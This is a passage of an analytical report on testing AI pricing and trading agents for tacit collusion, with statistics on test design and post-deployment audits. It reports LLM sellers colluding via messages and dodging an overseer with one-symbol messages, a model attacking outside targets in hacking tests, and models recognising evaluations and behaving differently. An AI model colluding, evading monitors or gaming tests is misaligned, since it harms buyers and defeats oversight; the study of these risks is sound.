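Changing the list of strategies that firms choose from can remove most of the collusion. In *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*, Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025) let two firms choose the learning rate, exploration rate and discount factor of Q-learning programs that started untrained. The only equilibrium had prices slightly above the competitive level. Other combinations of settings were more collusive, but in each of them at least one firm could earn more by changing its own settings.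 The researchers conclude that strong collusion requires the designers to coordinate.

Luo and colleagues' results suggest that this conclusion does not extend to programs trained in advance. Trained programs avoid much of the costly early learning, during which a rival can exploit them. Frick cites a related argument by den Boer and colleagues that firms might abandon Q-learning if rivals could exploit it during training.

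Sometimes the result depends on which strategies are available to choose from. *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues, 2026) studies firms that choose only how fast their programs learn. Each program can price high or low, and all eventually settle on the low, competitive price. If undercutting gains more against a high-priced rival than against a low-priced one, a firm always benefits from learning faster, so there is no equilibrium in learning speeds.

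Harrington's two booksellers are in this position, because pricing low gains 2 against a high-priced rival and 1 against a low-priced one. If they chose from a finite list of programs, both would pick the fastest, and adding a faster one would change the result again. When pricing low gains more against a low-priced rival than against a high-priced one, firms can prefer slow programs that make high prices last longer, which a test that looked only at final prices would miss.

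The tester should therefore include a strategy designed to exploit the agent under test. The tester also needs a fixed price limit, because a collusive agent won't shift an equilibrium that is already collusive.

#### The number of simulations

With two firms and ten strategies, there are 55 pairings, and an eleventh strategy adds 11 more. If the agents are language models, testing those 11 pairings with 20 runs of 300 rounds each takes 132,000 calls. Twenty runs may be too few. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models in five one-round games, and the share of comparisons with a detectable difference levelled off only at about 150 runs. If pricing tests needed as many, the 11 pairings would take 990,000 calls.

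The number also grows quickly with more firms. Ten strategies can form 715 different four-firm markets, and an eleventh adds 286. One shortcut that Wellman and colleagues describe is to let each player control several firms. Lee's four-firm markets with Gemini and DeepSeek can be arranged this way, with each player choosing a model for two firms:

| | Other two firms use Gemini | Other two firms use DeepSeek |
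|---|---|---|
| **Two firms use Gemini** | Δ 0.72, price 2.29 | Δ 0.59, price 1.82 |
| **Two firms use DeepSeek** | Δ 0.87, price 1.82 | Δ 0.24, price 1.51 |

Here Δ is for the player's own two firms. Each player does best by choosing the model that the other has not chosen, so the market ends up with two firms using each model and a price of 1.82. Gemini therefore fails and DeepSeek passes, the same verdicts as from swapping one model for the other.

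In reality, each firm chooses alone. Checking whether a single firm would switch requires markets split three to one, where three firms share a strategy and the fourth chooses separately. Lee did not run these markets. Another shortcut does simulate them, but it leaves out the markets split two and two, where Lee found the highest Δ.

#### Markets that never settle

A payoff table reduces each pairing to an average profit, which can mislead if prices keep changing. Bichler and colleagues found mixed markets in which one agent repeatedly set a high price and another undercut it. They ran each of these markets once, for 300 rounds. They do not call the patterns equilibria because they did not test whether either agent could have earned more with a different strategy.

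A tester can still calculate average profits in such a market, but the averages may depend on when the run stops. It would be sensible to calculate the equilibrium at several run lengths and give no verdict if the price changes much between them. Luo and colleagues found a different equilibrium at 10,000 rounds than at 3,000.

### Comparing the verdicts on one agent

The equilibrium criterion and a price ceiling can give different results for the same agent, as they do for the fast learner with a random starting table. In self-play, this learner's Δ reaches about 0.65, which corresponds to a steady price of about 1.68. It would fail a ceiling of 1.556, the steady price that matches the consumer-surplus limit in the sample pass rule.

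The agent would pass the equilibrium criterion if the other nine Q-learning strategies were already in use. The trained programs exploit it, so it has zero weight in the equilibrium mix, and its regret is about 7% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit. Firms that chose software by profit would not buy it, so the equilibrium price would not change.

The result is less clear if firms already use UCB programs. When Luo and colleagues added the same Q-learning program to the UCB strategies, it made up 48% of the new equilibrium mix. They do not report the profits when it was paired with UCB programs, so it is unclear whether prices rose or fell. But the UCB programs were already highly collusive, so the agent could pass because prices had little room to rise. A certificate based on this criterion would have to name the strategies in the comparison and be renewed when an important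 new product appeared.

The price ceiling is the safer pass rule. Some sellers will install an agent without comparing its profits with the alternatives, and if two competitors install the same one, their customers pay the self-play price. Equilibrium analysis is more useful for choosing test opponents, because the equilibrium mix gives an estimate of how often the agent would meet each of them.

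## Tests for trading and bidding agents

A shop's pricing agent posts a price and waits for customers, but a trading agent on a stock exchange usually trades through an order book, a list of all standing offers to buy and sell. The highest offer to buy is the best bid, the lowest offer to sell is the best ask, and the gap between them is the spread. If the best bid is 99.98 and the best ask is 100.02, a trader buying 1,000 shares at once pays 0.02 per share more than the midpoint, or 20 more in total. The agent can accept a standing offer or post its own, which it can cancel a moment later.

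Because the same agent may buy and sell, a high price is no longer a sign of harm by itself. Colluding bidders in an auction want a low price. Suppose two companies value a licence at 100 and 90, and the winner pays the second-highest bid. If both bid what the licence is worth to them, the seller receives 90. If the company that values it at 90 doesn't bid, the seller receives only the minimum price, say 50.

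Traders have private information. Someone who learns that a company is worth more than its share price can profit by buying, and that profit pays for the research. Traders who post standing offers lose money to the better informed, so they widen the spread between their buying and selling prices to cover their losses. A wide spread can therefore be fully competitive, so the tester needs a benchmark market where traders have the same private information as in the test.

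The simulator should also delay each order by as much as it would be delayed in use. Most simulations proceed in rounds and wait for every agent to answer, but on an exchange, an agent that takes two seconds to respond may find that the offer has gone.

Δ can still measure the traders' profits, but it doesn't show who paid for them. Other measures cover more of the possible harm:

| Outcome | How to measure it | Who loses when it worsens |
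|---|---|---|
| Cost of trading | Average spread, and how far a large order moves the price | Anyone who has to trade quickly |
| Auction revenue | Amount raised, compared with competitive bidding | The seller |
| Price accuracy | Average distance between the price and the true value | Anyone who relies on the price |
| Volatility | Price swings that changes in true value don't explain | Anyone who trades during a swing |
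| Gains from trade | Share of the possible gains that traders realise | Buyers and sellers who miss a deal |

Price accuracy is hard to measure in a real market. In a simulation it is easy, because the tester chose the true value.

### Language-model sellers in a double auction

In a double auction, buyers and sellers both name prices. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) simulated one in which five sellers and five buyers, all language models, traded an unnamed metal for 30 rounds. Each lot cost its seller $80 and was worth $100 to any buyer. In each round, every agent could name a price for one lot. The auction matched the highest bids with the lowest asks, and a pair traded at the average of its two prices if the bid was at least as high as the ask. The researchers took $90, the midpoint between the seller's cost and the buyer's value,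 as the competitive price.

In the standard version, each seller could send the other sellers one message per round. The researchers then removed the messages, changed the models, or added pressure from outside:

| Condition | Average trade price | 95% confidence interval | Sellers' total profit | Lots traded (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers can send messages | $90.52 | 88.06 to 92.87 | $451 | 43 |
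| No messages | $87.71 | 86.18 to 89.69 | $613 | 79 |
| Messages, with an overseer | $86.24 | 85.15 to 87.30 | $365 | 58 |
| Messages, with pressure from the CEO | $96.26 | 95.84 to 96.60 | $378 | 23 |
| Messages, with both | $96.16 | 95.65 to 96.55 | $450 | 28 |
| All sellers GPT-4.1 | $91.44 | 89.57 to 93.22 | $603 | 53 |
| Three GPT-4.1, two Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $89.37 | 87.82 to 90.97 | $638 | 68 |
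| All sellers Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $88.63 | 86.33 to 90.97 | $536 | 62 |

The last column divides the profit by the average margin over the $80 cost. The result is only a rough guide because the paper averages prices by round, not by trade.

Messages led sellers to ask for higher and more similar prices. Without messages, sellers stopped asking for more than $90 after the first ten rounds. The effect on the prices buyers paid is less certain because the confidence intervals overlap.

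Mixing models produced the highest total profit, but the profit differences among the three groups could be due to chance. The Claude sellers were more willing to lower their asking prices to get a deal.

**The overseer** was another model that read the sellers' messages. If it found clear collusion, the sellers could send at most five characters per message from then on. Some kept messaging with single symbols such as "~" and "↓", which could mean keeping the price or lowering it, but prices fell.

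**Pressure from the CEO** raised prices by almost $6, and under that pressure the overseer made hardly any difference. The CEO's message told each seller that the company was tracking its average trade price and would decommission it if its margins were poor. A seller acting alone would also refuse cheap deals under that threat, so the increase need not come from coordination. Agrawal and colleagues mention this possibility.

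The choice of $90 as the competitive price is a larger problem. With five identical buyers and five identical sellers, everyone is willing to trade at any price between $80 and $100. If all the others name $96, no agent can gain by naming something else, so $96 is as much a one-round Nash equilibrium as $90. The $90 benchmark is only the price that splits the gains evenly. A tester can avoid this by adding a sixth seller, which should push the competitive price down to $80, or by giving the traders different costs and values so that supply and demand meet at one price.

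The number of trades may be the more worrying result. The agents could have traded 150 lots, each worth $20 in combined gains to the buyer and seller. By the estimate above, they traded about half of these lots without messages and less than a third with messages. A test that measured only prices or sellers' profits would have missed most of this loss.

These figures are out of date, since several generations of models have replaced GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which date from early 2025. *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* is also dated. It tested 13 models from 2025 in a sealed-bid auction with an optional chat channel, and a judging model scored the games for illegal conduct. The share of games that scored at least 7 out of 10 ranged from 19% to 75%, depending on the model. The agents openly proposed minimum prices and took turns winning, so their collusion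 was explicit rather than tacit.

Newer work makes these experiments harder to interpret. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) repeated Vernon Smith's classic double auction with language models, which did not match human traders, who reliably realise nearly all the possible gains. If prices among such agents settle above the competitive level even without collusion, a high price can't count as evidence of collusion. Neither can lowering an ask by one cent at a time, which Agrawal and colleagues treat as a possible signal between sellers. A test therefore needs a control in which the agents can't coordinate. For example, the tester could shuffle the traders into new groups every round and erase their memory of earlier rounds.

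### Learning traders and their two routes to high profits

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, studied agents that trade on private information. Their simulated market has four kinds of participant:

- Two speculators, each a Q-learning program, know the asset's true value in the current round.
- Noise traders buy or sell for unrelated reasons, such as a need for cash.
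- Other investors ignore the news. They buy when the price is below the asset's long-run average value and sell when it is above.
- A market maker sees the combined orders of the speculators and noise traders, but not who placed them. It sets the price and takes whatever position is left over.

A speculator that places a larger order earns its margin on more units, but it also pushes the price towards the true value and shrinks the margin for both. Collusion here means trading less. Let d be the gap between the true value and the long-run average, and λ the amount by which each unit ordered moves the price. If both speculators order x, each earns on average

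profit = x × (d − 2λx)

In the one-round Nash equilibrium, each orders d/(3λ). A cartel would have each order d/(4λ). For an asset with a long-run average of 100 and a true value of 106, this gives:

| | Average price | Pricing error | Profit (competition = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition (Δ = 0) | 104.0 | 2.0 | 100 |
| Δ = 0.75 | 103.5 | 2.5 | 109 |
| Cartel (Δ = 1) | 103.0 | 3.0 | 112.5 |

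The middle row matters because Dou and colleagues found a Δ of about 0.75 when there was little noise. Profits were then about 10% above the competitive level, but the pricing error is 25% larger than under competition. A tester who looked only at the traders' extra profit would underestimate the loss of price accuracy.

The programs reached high profits in two ways, depending mainly on the amount of noise.

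With **little noise**, last round's price reveals roughly how much the other speculator ordered. Both programs order moderately as long as the price moves moderately. If the price moves too far towards the true value, both order aggressively for about two rounds and then return to smaller orders. To check this, the researchers added an unexpected order from noise traders. An order worth 0.25% of a speculator's usual order had no effect on average, while orders worth 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all set off reactions of similar size. Green and Porter's theory of collusion under uncertainty predicts such a threshold.

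With **a lot of noise**, the price reveals too little for this to work, but profits are still high because of a flaw in the learning. Suppose a program places a large buy order just as noise traders are buying. The price jumps, the program loses heavily, and it records a low value for large orders. It then stops placing them, so nothing corrects the low value. After a lucky gain, the recorded value is too high, but the program keeps placing the same order and the value comes down. Large orders are the most exposed to noise, so both programs end up avoiding them. Dou and colleagues call the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and this one "artificial stupidity".

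As noise increases, Δ therefore falls and later rises again. The paper finds supracompetitive profits at every noise level, but a later summary for the European Central Bank, *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026), describes the middle of the range as free of collusion. Either way, a tester who chose a single noise level for convenience could easily pick the one at which the agents appear least collusive. The two mechanisms also need different remedies, since making prices harder to interpret would weaken the retaliation but could strengthen the learning flaw. If few investors ignore the news, only the learning flaw appears, at any noise level.

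Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because the Wharton paper rules out any agreement or intent. This is a fair point about blame, especially for the learning flaw, but it matters less for a market test.

The stronger, practical objection is that the simulations took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle. Dou and colleagues answer that hedge funds already train trading programs in simulated markets before using them. But a program that a fund trains alone will face programs it didn't train with when it starts trading, and frozen Q-learning programs for pricing lost most of their high prices in that situation. Retaliation between trading programs might break down in the same way. Avoiding large orders doesn't depend on a particular partner, so that behavior is more likely to survive. A stranger test, which pairs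 programs that were trained separately, could check both predictions.

Programs that plan ahead may do a different kind of harm. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026), a follow-up with the same co-authors, added investors who buy when prices have been rising. Without communicating, the speculators learned to push the price above the true value together, let these investors follow, and then sell to them. Volatility is the clearest symptom in this case, so the test should measure both volatility and price accuracy.

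### The tests that financial rules already require

Unlike shops, investment firms in Europe already have a legal duty to test their algorithms before use. The main text is the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017). It applies to firms engaged in algorithmic trading and covers each new algorithm and each substantial update. The firm must have a fixed method for testing, and a person chosen by its senior management must approve the release. The tests have to ensure that the algorithm:

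- does not behave in an unintended way
- complies with the firm's legal obligations and the exchange's rules
- does not contribute to disorderly trading
- keeps working in stressed markets, and can be switched off if necessary.

The firm must also check that the algorithm and the exchange's system pass data and orders to each other correctly. It must do most of the testing in an environment separate from its live trading systems. The firm can build this environment or use one from an exchange, a broker or a vendor, but it remains responsible for the result. Before release, it must cap the number and size of the algorithm's orders, the positions it can hold and the number of exchanges it can use.

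In February 2026 ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, published non-binding guidance on how supervisors should apply these rules, the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). ESMA asks firms to show that their systems can handle twice their highest trading volume of the previous six months. It says firms should consider testing again after certain changes, including retraining a machine-learning component, and warns that many small adjustments can add up to a large one. A firm that buys its algorithm from a vendor stays fully responsible for compliance. ESMA also notes that neither the regulation nor the directive behind it deals specifically with AI, and that the EU's AI Act does not currently class AI-based trading as high-risk.

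The United Kingdom kept the regulation when it left the EU. The version in force there in February 2026 has the same requirements for methods, environments and limits.

These testing provisions mainly address malfunction and disorder. None mentions collusion or covers how several firms' algorithms behave together. A supervisor would find it hard to treat tacit collusion as "unintended" behaviour, because an algorithm that earns more by trading less is doing what its owner wanted. The market around it may also look orderly. The manipulation in Dou's follow-up project fits the rules better, because it makes prices unstable and because ESMA says that tests should also help to prevent abusive practices.

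A firm that tests a trading algorithm by replaying recorded market data can miss a bubble that the algorithm would help cause in a live market. The other traders in the recording don't respond to the algorithm's orders, so nobody follows the price up and no bubble forms. For this reason, Goldstein argues that it is not enough to analyse each algorithm in isolation. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) points out that no single firm's live trading records can show whether agents are colluding or moving as a herd, and that few studies have observed agents trading together in a live market.

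### What a market test would add

A market test could use the separate environment that firms already need, but it would have to fill that environment with traders that react.

**The order book** should follow the matching rules of the exchange where the firm will use the agent, because a test with different rules can find problems that wouldn't occur there and miss some that would. In the sealed-bid auctions with chat, trades took place at the midpoint between bid and ask. One seller and one buyer exploited this by agreeing on an ask of 40 and a bid of 64, which put both at the front of the queue and still gave them a price of 52. On an ordinary exchange, a trade takes place at the price of the earlier offer, so the same plan could have cost one of them 12.

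The simulator should also include every channel the agent can use. In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, Byrd (2025) simulated a trading agent that could post to a social media feed read by other traders. A test without the feed would miss one way the agent could move the price.

**The other traders** should include market makers and speculators that learn, investors who follow trends, and noise traders. Some should be copies of the agent under test. Markets can work well even when individual traders are naive, but *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that the argument for this assumes their mistakes are independent. If half the traders run the same model, they may all misread the same news. The tester could run the market with one copy, then with copies making up a quarter of the traders, then half, and check whether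 market quality suddenly drops.

**A shock test** shows what happens when liquidity disappears. The tester could have one trader sell a very large amount, or remove half the market makers, while leaving the asset's true value unchanged. The tester would then measure how far the price falls and how long the spread takes to recover. An agent that trades well on a calm day may stop posting offers during the shock, and other copies of it may stop too.

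**The pass criterion** should compare two versions of the same market, one with the agent and one with the firm's present algorithm in its place. If both versions use the same sequence of true values and noise orders, less of the difference between them is due to chance. A simple rule might allow the average spread and pricing error to rise by at most 10%, and require that the traders realise at least as much of the possible gains and that the market recovers from the shock at least as quickly. Two speculators with a Δ of 0.75 would fail if they replaced competitive ones, because their pricing error is 25% larger. As with pricing agents, the rule also needs a fixed limit.

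Goldstein considers simulated results quite credible because algorithms cannot distinguish a laboratory from a real market. This is true of a Q-learning program but less clearly true of a language model. The simulated market may also not resemble the real one. In the experiments by Dou and colleagues, the amount of noise and the number of investors who ignore the news determined which mechanism appeared. A tester can only estimate both, so the test should cover several values of each.

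Three noise levels and two proportions of such investors give six combinations, or 12 conditions when each is run with and without a shock. At 20 runs of 300 rounds per condition, a single language-model agent among conventional algorithms would need 72,000 model calls, and a market with ten copies of the agent would need 720,000. The control runs cost little if the firm's present algorithm is conventional.

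## What a passed test shows

An agent that passes a market test may still harm buyers. The tester may have run too few markets to see a rare failure, left out the situation in which the agent fails, or built a market unlike the real one. The agent may also have recognised the test and changed its behaviour.

### Too few runs

Suppose a tester runs 20 markets and none of them ends with high prices. If the true share of bad runs is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean result is

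p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A test with no failures in 20 runs rules out only failure rates above 13.9% at 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same limit.

| Runs, all clean | Highest failure rate still plausible | Model calls (two agents, 300 rounds) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 12,000 |
| 59 | 5.0% | 35,400 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 60,000 |
| 299 | 1.0% | 179,400 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 1.8 million |

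The sample pass rule is weaker than the first row because it allows two bad runs out of 20. An agent with exactly two bad runs could have a true failure rate as high as 28%. An agent that goes wrong in 20% of its runs would meet that condition about 21% of the time. If its developer could retake the test with fresh runs, the agent would have a 68% chance of meeting the condition at least once in five attempts. The tester should therefore count the runs from every attempt, not just the last.

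A small test can easily miss a rare failure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives an example from cybersecurity, in which the UK government's AI Security Institute ran the model through simulated hacking exercises. When the instructions didn't mention internet access, the model took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. With a more explicit ban, it still did so in 2 of 500. At that rate, a test of 20 runs would miss the failure 92% of the time.

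More runs give stronger evidence, but a test that allows no failures will reject many good agents. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would fail a 299-run test 78% of the time. Allowing one failure in 473 runs gives the same confidence, and the same agent would fail 68% of the time. The number of runs to require depends on how widely firms will use the agent. A 1% failure rate matters more for a product that sets prices in 10,000 local markets than for one that a single shop uses.

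The limit should be calculated from the number of runs, because rounds within a run share a history. Twenty runs scored over their last 50 rounds contain 1,000 rounds, and 1,000 successes would lower the limit to 0.3% if they were independent. But once two agents have settled at 1.90, each sees a long record of 1.90 in its prompt and usually charges it again, so another round adds almost no information. The first few prices can affect the rest of the run. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, Riemer and colleagues restarted runs from each round to see which decisions changed later profits. The first two rounds always had such a large effect that the researchers left them out of the analysis.

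A standard correction for this is

effective sample = runs × rounds / [1 + (rounds − 1) × r]

where r is the correlation between two rounds of the same run. With an r of 0.9, the 1,000 rounds are worth about 22 independent ones, hardly more than the 20 runs they came from.

If a tester runs one frozen Q-learning agent 300 times, the results describe that copy, because all the runs depend on the same training session. If the developer retrains the agent before release, the result is a different agent, and the 300 runs provide little evidence about it.

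### Situations that nobody tested

If all 299 runs use the same prompt, the same rivals and steady demand, the result covers only that situation. In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) raise this objection to Harrington's proposal to simulate an algorithm's behaviour. They quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who wrote in 1970 that testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs but never to show their absence". They argue that a pricing algorithm takes in so many kinds of changing data that a tester can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. In use, the algorithm may also meet inputs that no regulator thought to simulate.

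Dijkstra's remark is too strong for very small programs. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso could follow their frozen Q-learning pairs from all 225 possible situations. But if a language model is given the last 20 rounds of the same market, there are 225²⁰ possible price histories, or more than 10⁴⁷. Even a coarse selection is too expensive to test in full. Combining 59 prompts, 20 sets of rivals in a four-firm market and 18 market conditions gives 21,240 situations. Testing each one in 20 runs of 300 rounds would take about 510 million model calls.

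The best remedy is probably to draw a new prompt, new rivals and new market conditions at random for each run. If 299 such runs are all clean, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the agent fails in less than 1% of cases drawn from the same range. This takes no more runs than testing a single situation 299 times, and the conclusion is much more useful.

The conclusion is still an average over the range, weighted by how often the tester drew each situation. A prompt that makes up 0.5% of the draws and always leads to high prices has a 22% chance of never appearing in 299 runs. If a popular software product later makes that prompt its default, the 1% figure no longer applies. Testers therefore need to combine random draws with a deliberate search for the worst ordinary prompts and rivals.

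The deployer can also limit the agent to the conditions that the tester covered. If costs, demand or the number of sellers move outside the tested range, the software hands pricing back to a person or a simpler tool. This won't catch every new situation, because each input can be within its tested range while the combination is new, and rivals can replace their software without the deployer noticing.

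Hartline and colleagues would rather check the data that algorithms record in use. Their objection is a good reason not to treat a pass as proof that an agent is safe, but testing is still useful. If an agent raises prices in an ordinary simulated market, the tester learns before any customer pays those prices that the agent can raise them.

### A market that is too simple

Some critics think simulated markets exaggerate collusion. Real firms face uncertain demand, unequal costs and regulators, and they worry about their reputations. Simple simulations leave most of this out. Repeatedly asking an agent to maximise profit in a small closed market may itself encourage it to think about retaliation. The high prices might disappear with more firms, unfamiliar rivals or sudden changes. If the critics are right, many failures would be false alarms, and a pass would be more reassuring than it looks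 because the agent competed even where collusion was unusually easy.

Riemer and colleagues reply that simple markets probably understate collusion. Real markets often have the same competitors for years, persistent patterns of demand and predictable seasons, all of which help people coordinate. The researchers also chose a market in which firms set prices rather than commit to quantities in advance because, according to economic theory, competition over prices should be fiercer. They also argue that the critics' objection would apply to any simulation.

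That last argument doesn't show that any particular simulation is accurate. The direction of the error seems to depend on what the simulation leaves out. In the researchers' experiments, adding a third firm lowered Δ, while adding noise made no clear difference. In the simulated electricity markets, transmission limits raised markups considerably. A tester therefore can't assume that an agent that passes in a simple market would pass in a realistic one.

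#### Comparing simulations with petrol stations

Field data could show how large the error is, but there is very little of it. The best-known example is still a study by Assad and colleagues, which found that markups at German petrol stations rose by 20 to 30%. Hartline and colleagues add that prices rose substantially after both firms in a two-firm market switched from manual to algorithmic pricing.

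The size of the increase allows a rough comparison. In the usual simulated market, the competitive price of 1.473 leaves a margin of 0.473 over cost. The table shows how much each result raises that margin, with the petrol stations' increase converted into an equivalent price:

| | Average price | Increase in margin |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, told to maximise profit | 1.554 | 17% |
| Equivalent of the German petrol stations | 1.57 to 1.61 | 20 to 30% |
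| Small DeepSeek model, told to maximise profit | 1.669 | 41% |
| Q-learning pairs in the 2026 audit | 1.775 | 64% |
| Monopoly price | 1.925 | 96% |

The simulated increases are of the same order as the increase in the field, although the Q-learning programs produced much larger ones. This comparison is only a weak check, because agreement on one number could easily be a coincidence. The petrol stations may also have priced above the competitive level before they switched, and their software and customers may have been quite different from those in the simulations.

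#### Checking the simulator against the deployer's market

A more useful check is to calibrate the simulator to the market where the firm will use the agent. The tester estimates demand and costs from sales records, then runs the firm's current pricing tool in the simulator. If the simulated prices, margins and reactions to rivals differ greatly from the recorded ones, the simulator needs more work before testers can use it to judge a new agent.

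Oxera's *The reality gap* explains why a perfect copy of a market is unrealistic. On an online marketplace, ranking algorithms interact continuously with advertising auctions, changing prices and users' behaviour. Investigations also have deadlines, and privacy rules lead firms to use synthetic or heavily aggregated data, which can hide the effect an investigator is looking for.

Oxera, an economics consultancy, suggests measuring the gap between the test and the live market instead of trying to eliminate it. An analyst estimates how strongly each factor predicts outcomes in each setting, then compares the estimates. In Oxera's hypothetical example, a regulator wants to know whether a marketplace favours its own products in search results. The marketplace's ownership of a product has an importance score of 0.35 in the live market but only 0.05 in the test, so the test would largely miss the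 favouritism. For a pricing tool, the analyst could compare how much its prices depend on rivals' latest prices, stock levels and the day of the week in the two settings.

The method seems sensible, though Oxera illustrates it only with made-up figures, and consultancies have a commercial interest in this kind of analysis. It also relies on live data from before the new agent enters the market, so a simulator could reproduce today's market very well and still be wrong about how rivals' software will respond to that agent.

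### Agents that recognise a test

In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. A dishonest developer could hide a pricing agent's collusive behaviour in the same way, a comparison that both Riemer et al. and Hartline et al. draw. A language model might also do something similar without anyone having planned it, if it recognises that it is being tested and behaves better as a result. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness".

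Frontier models often show evaluation awareness. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested GPT-6 Astra for deception and sabotage before OpenAI released it in September 2026. The model wrote that it might be in an evaluation in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it reasoned. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. The UK AI Security Institute found that the model often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes spotted mistakes in the simulation. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI found still more signs of evaluation awareness in the model's successor.

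Recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. None of this research concerns pricing. The closest evidence is that the warnings about government monitoring had no clear effect on the small DeepSeek model's Δ.

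An agent could also fail a test that it should have passed. OpenAI warns that a model may act carelessly because it wrongly believes it is in a toy environment. A pricing agent that treats its market as a game might try prices that it would not charge real customers.

An agent's reasoning can sometimes reveal that it has recognised a test, but reasoning that doesn't mention a test is only weak evidence that it hasn't. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that all the models it studied distinguish internally between evaluation and deployment. Riemer and colleagues infer from their experiment with the panel of judges that an agent could price competitively because it has recognised a test, without its reasoning showing this. But they changed the agent's prices themselves by altering the model's internal activity, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would hide its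 awareness without that intervention.

#### Leaked tests

An agent can also do well because its training data included the test. OpenAI says that testers can treat an evaluation in which the model reasons about its grading much like one it saw during training.

The usual pricing market is especially vulnerable to memorization, because researchers have published its prompts, demand formula and competitive price many times. GPT-5.4, for example, priced almost exactly at the competitive level when told to avoid collusion. It may have worked out that price from its sales, stayed near the prices in its opening history, or remembered the published price. A tester could separate these explanations by raising the unit cost from 1 to 1.2, which moves the competitive price from 1.473 to 1.650, and starting the agents well away from both prices. An agent that still drifted towards 1.473 would probably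 be remembering it.

Private tests that change regularly make this kind of recall less useful, but a model can still recognise the format, because a market with two firms, a unit cost and a table of past prices looks much the same with new numbers.

#### Making the test look like ordinary use

The best remedy for evaluation awareness is to test the agent on the kind of input it will receive in use. OpenAI tried this for coding by taking 54,218 tasks from its own past work and letting the new model produce the next step, while another model simulated the tools' responses. When a judging model had to pick the real record from a pair, it picked the simulated one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart.

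This should be easier for pricing, because the agent often sees only a table of numbers and needs no simulated company around it. A deployer could give the agent real price histories from the deployer's own data feed and compare its answers with those it gives to similar histories in the market test. A large difference would be reason to distrust the test. However, the comparison covers only one decision at a time, because the rivals in a recorded history can't respond to the agent's new price.

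The tester can also measure how easily models recognise that they are being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) provides a tool for this that works with any test built for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software. A tester could keep revising a market test until current models can't distinguish it from ordinary use, but would have to check again whenever a more capable model appeared.

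A more direct approach is to change the model's internal activity during the test so that it behaves as if in ordinary use. Riemer and colleagues suggest this for certification. They cite Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently under test and then removed the difference this way. It is less clear whether the method would work on a model that learned to behave differently under test by itself. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which a shop that rents a commercial model doesn't have.

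## Auditing agents after deployment

Regulators can still audit the real prices set by an agent that behaves well only when it recognises a test. Hartline and colleagues propose that each seller keep a log while its pricing algorithm is in use. A regulator would then run a statistical test on the log to see whether the seller could have earned more by pricing differently. The regulator would not need the algorithm's code or a simulated market.

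### How the audit works

For every round, the log contains:

- the probability with which the algorithm chose each permitted price
- the price it then posted
- the number of units it sold.

From these the auditor estimates calibrated regret, which economists also call swap regret. The auditor takes each price the agent used and finds the one replacement that would have earned the most in the same rounds. Calibrated regret is the average gain per round from making all these replacements:

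regret = sum over prices p of the largest average, over replacements q, of [probability of p × (profit at q − profit at p)]

Suppose that a rival in the usual two-firm market always charges the monopoly price of 1.925, while the agent varies its price:

| Agent's price | Share of rounds | Units sold | Profit | Best replacement | Contribution to regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.925 | 80% | 36.5 | 33.75 | 1.66 | 0.8 × 7.42 = 5.94 |
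| 1.66 | 10% | 62.4 | 41.17 | None | 0 |
| 1.473 | 10% | 77.8 | 36.80 | 1.66 | 0.1 × 4.37 = 0.44 |

The agent's regret is about 6.4 per round. An agent that always charged 1.66 would have none.

The calculation keeps the rival's prices fixed, so regret includes the profit an agent forgoes by not undercutting, even if undercutting might have started a price war. Two agents that hold the monopoly price each have a regret of 7.4, the amount either could gain in one round by undercutting. Regret is zero at the competitive price.

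A real auditor doesn't have the demand formula and sees only what the agent sold at the price it posted. To estimate sales at the other prices, the auditor divides the units sold in each round by the probability that the agent would post that price, and counts zero for every other price in that round. In the example, a round at 1.66 counts as 624 units instead of 62.4. The agent posts 1.66 in about one round in ten, so the average over all rounds comes out at 62.4. The method works only if prices vary, so an agent that always charges the same price has to add occasional random ones.

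The auditor may not know the seller's cost either, so it calculates the regret for every cost in a plausible range and keeps the lowest figure. It then adds a margin of error, and the seller passes if the total is at most twice the target regret.

### Why low regret counts as competition

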